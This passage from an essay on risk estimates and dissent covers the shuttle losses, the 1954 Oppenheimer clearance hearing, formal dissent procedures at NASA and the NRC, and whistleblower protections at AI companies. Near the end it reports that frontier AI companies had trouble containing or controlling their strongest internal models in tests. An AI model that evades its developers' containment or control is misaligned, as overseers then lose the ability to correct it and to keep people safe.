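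The loss of *Columbia* in February 2003 strengthened Vaughan's case because different managers had repeated the pattern. Insulating foam had hit shuttles on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Then a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. An analysis of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles in the early 1990s had identified foam from the fuel tank as a source of risk. Two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon noted that separate NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles.

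### The estimates against the record

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right throughout, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39 percent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in a million. Unlike most disputes about catastrophe, this one ended with a clear answer, because the shuttle flew often enough to test the two estimates.

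The engineers were still too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), NASA's Teri Hamlin used everything the agency had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk at different dates. Benjamin and colleagues give her result for the first flight as 1 in 12, while collectSPACE gives the study's figures as 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 from then until *Challenger*. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40 percent after engineers redesigned the boosters, but later rose by about 80 percent when a change in how workers applied the tank's foam caused more debris to hit the shuttle.

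At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only an 8 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. NASA may have been lucky, or the recalculated risk may be somewhat too high. Either way, Mulloy was wrong to treat those 24 flights as a strong reason not to add a temperature limit.

A proper risk study before 1986 would have helped, but it would probably have missed much of the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed study would have found at the time. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such a study would have reported about 1 in 50. Their estimate is a rare, if rough, measurement of argument error.

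### Removing Oppenheimer

By 1953 Lewis Strauss, who had urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and in December the Commission suspended his security clearance and sent him a list of charges.

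Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist relatives, friends and students, and lies he had told security officers during the war. The last charge concerned his advice. The Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, wrote that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision and had discouraged other scientists from working on it. He added that the opposition, of which Oppenheimer was the most powerful member, had "definitely slowed down its development". The Commission itself had asked for his advice in 1949, and the other committee members present had agreed with it.

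A board of three men (a university president, an industrialist and a chemist) heard the case in April and May 1954. The procedure favored the Commission in several ways:

- Oppenheimer did not have the presumption of innocence that a defendant has in court.
- The board spent a week reading the FBI's file with the Commission's lawyer before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see it.
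- Oppenheimer could not see the classified evidence against him, because the Commission had suspended his clearance.
- The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.

Edward Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better than Oppenheimer's. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during World War II, told the board that it should never decide whether a man may serve his country based on his having expressed strong opinions.

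The board voted 2 to 1 against restoring the clearance. The majority found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about employing him. On June 29, a day before his clearance would have expired, the Commission also voted against him, 4 to 1. Its majority wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion of the bomb, and based the decision on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his associations. Strauss voted with the majority, and the only dissenter was Henry Smyth, who, like Oppenheimer, had advised against the bomb in 1949.

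In *Oppenheimer*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) considers the affair a political attack and the hearing deliberately unfair. But he thinks that Oppenheimer failed the security standards of 1954, and that the Commission would probably have revoked his clearance even if it had followed its own rules. Oppenheimer admitted that he had repeatedly lied to security officers, and his only explanation was that he had been an idiot.

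There were real grounds for removing Oppenheimer, and they were also a convenient pretext. To judge whether such grounds are a pretext, an outsider can ask whether officials had known the same facts before and ignored them. Strauss was already a member of the Commission in 1947, when it cleared Oppenheimer despite knowing about most of his associations, and Oppenheimer gave his advice on the hydrogen bomb after that.

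The hearing could not show whether his advice had been wrong, because the board examined his character and motives instead.

The case's effect on later advisers is difficult to measure because people who decide to keep quiet rarely leave a record. When a student at MIT tried to organize a protest in 1954, Wellerstein writes, his professors told him not to draw attention to himself. But Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe, who both testified for Oppenheimer, later joined Eisenhower's science advisory committee, where Bethe argued for a ban on nuclear tests. Eminent scientists could evidently still give unwelcome advice, though less famous ones had more reason to worry.

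In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". Wellerstein points out that the government overturned the result on procedural grounds without declaring that Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance.

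### Formal rights to dissent

After *Columbia*, NASA gave its engineering and safety officials more independence from project managers and set up a formal procedure for dissent. Someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a higher-level review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, much as Mazur had wanted scientists to do, and take this document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. If someone had used this procedure in January 1986, Aldrich would have heard about the O-rings. But the procedure works only if someone objects, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked for objections.

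In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight was safe, but that is only weak evidence that Griffin was right. In February 2009, by contrast, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to launch. Managers postponed another *Discovery* flight because engineers could not yet show that a broken valve would be harmless, and the shuttle flew the next month after more tests.

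The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, which normally includes someone from a list the dissenter proposes, reviews the filing. A senior manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal.

Two dissents at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had different outcomes. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to rules that let reactors run with cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001, members of the agency's independent advisory committee on reactor safety found that some of his concerns had merit, and the NRC added research on them. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a dissent in 2013 arguing that its reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they could withstand newly studied earthquake faults. The NRC rejected the dissent and his appeal in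 2014.

These examples suggest that people use the procedures, and that dissent more often leads to delay or further study than to a reversal. There are too few examples to show how well the procedures work in general. The number of filings would not show this either, since a low number might mean that managers listen early or that employees are afraid to file. The procedures at least bring the dissenter's reasons to someone with the power to act on them, and create a record that others can check later.

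### Dissent inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies had few such rights until recently. In 2024 journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares in the company if they criticized it. OpenAI then dropped the terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff report dangers anonymously to company boards, regulators and independent experts.

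California's SB 53 put part of this into law by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report a danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and report to directors and senior officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

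The law goes further than NASA's procedure because an employee can take a warning outside the organization. It is narrower in that it does not protect a programmer whose job has nothing to do with safety, or require anyone to answer the dissenter's argument before a model's release. It is unclear how specific a warning must be. Boisjoly could explain why cold would slow the seals but could not put a number on the danger, and an AI researcher with a similar worry might not know whether the law applied. The state attorney general will not start publishing anonymous summaries of the reports until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell whether employees use the law or whether their reports change anything.

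On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether the companies should keep future models for their own use.

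OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither response resembles NASA managers' insistence that the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight was 1 in 100,000. The gap between staff and leaders may also be smaller than it was at NASA. But "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and people who agree that a model is unsafe may have very different risks in mind.

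Either company could find out by repeating Feynman's exercise. Before a release, it could ask its leaders and the people who tested the model to write down privately how likely they think a serious accident is. The directors could then compare the answers and ask both groups to explain any large difference while there was still time to postpone the release.
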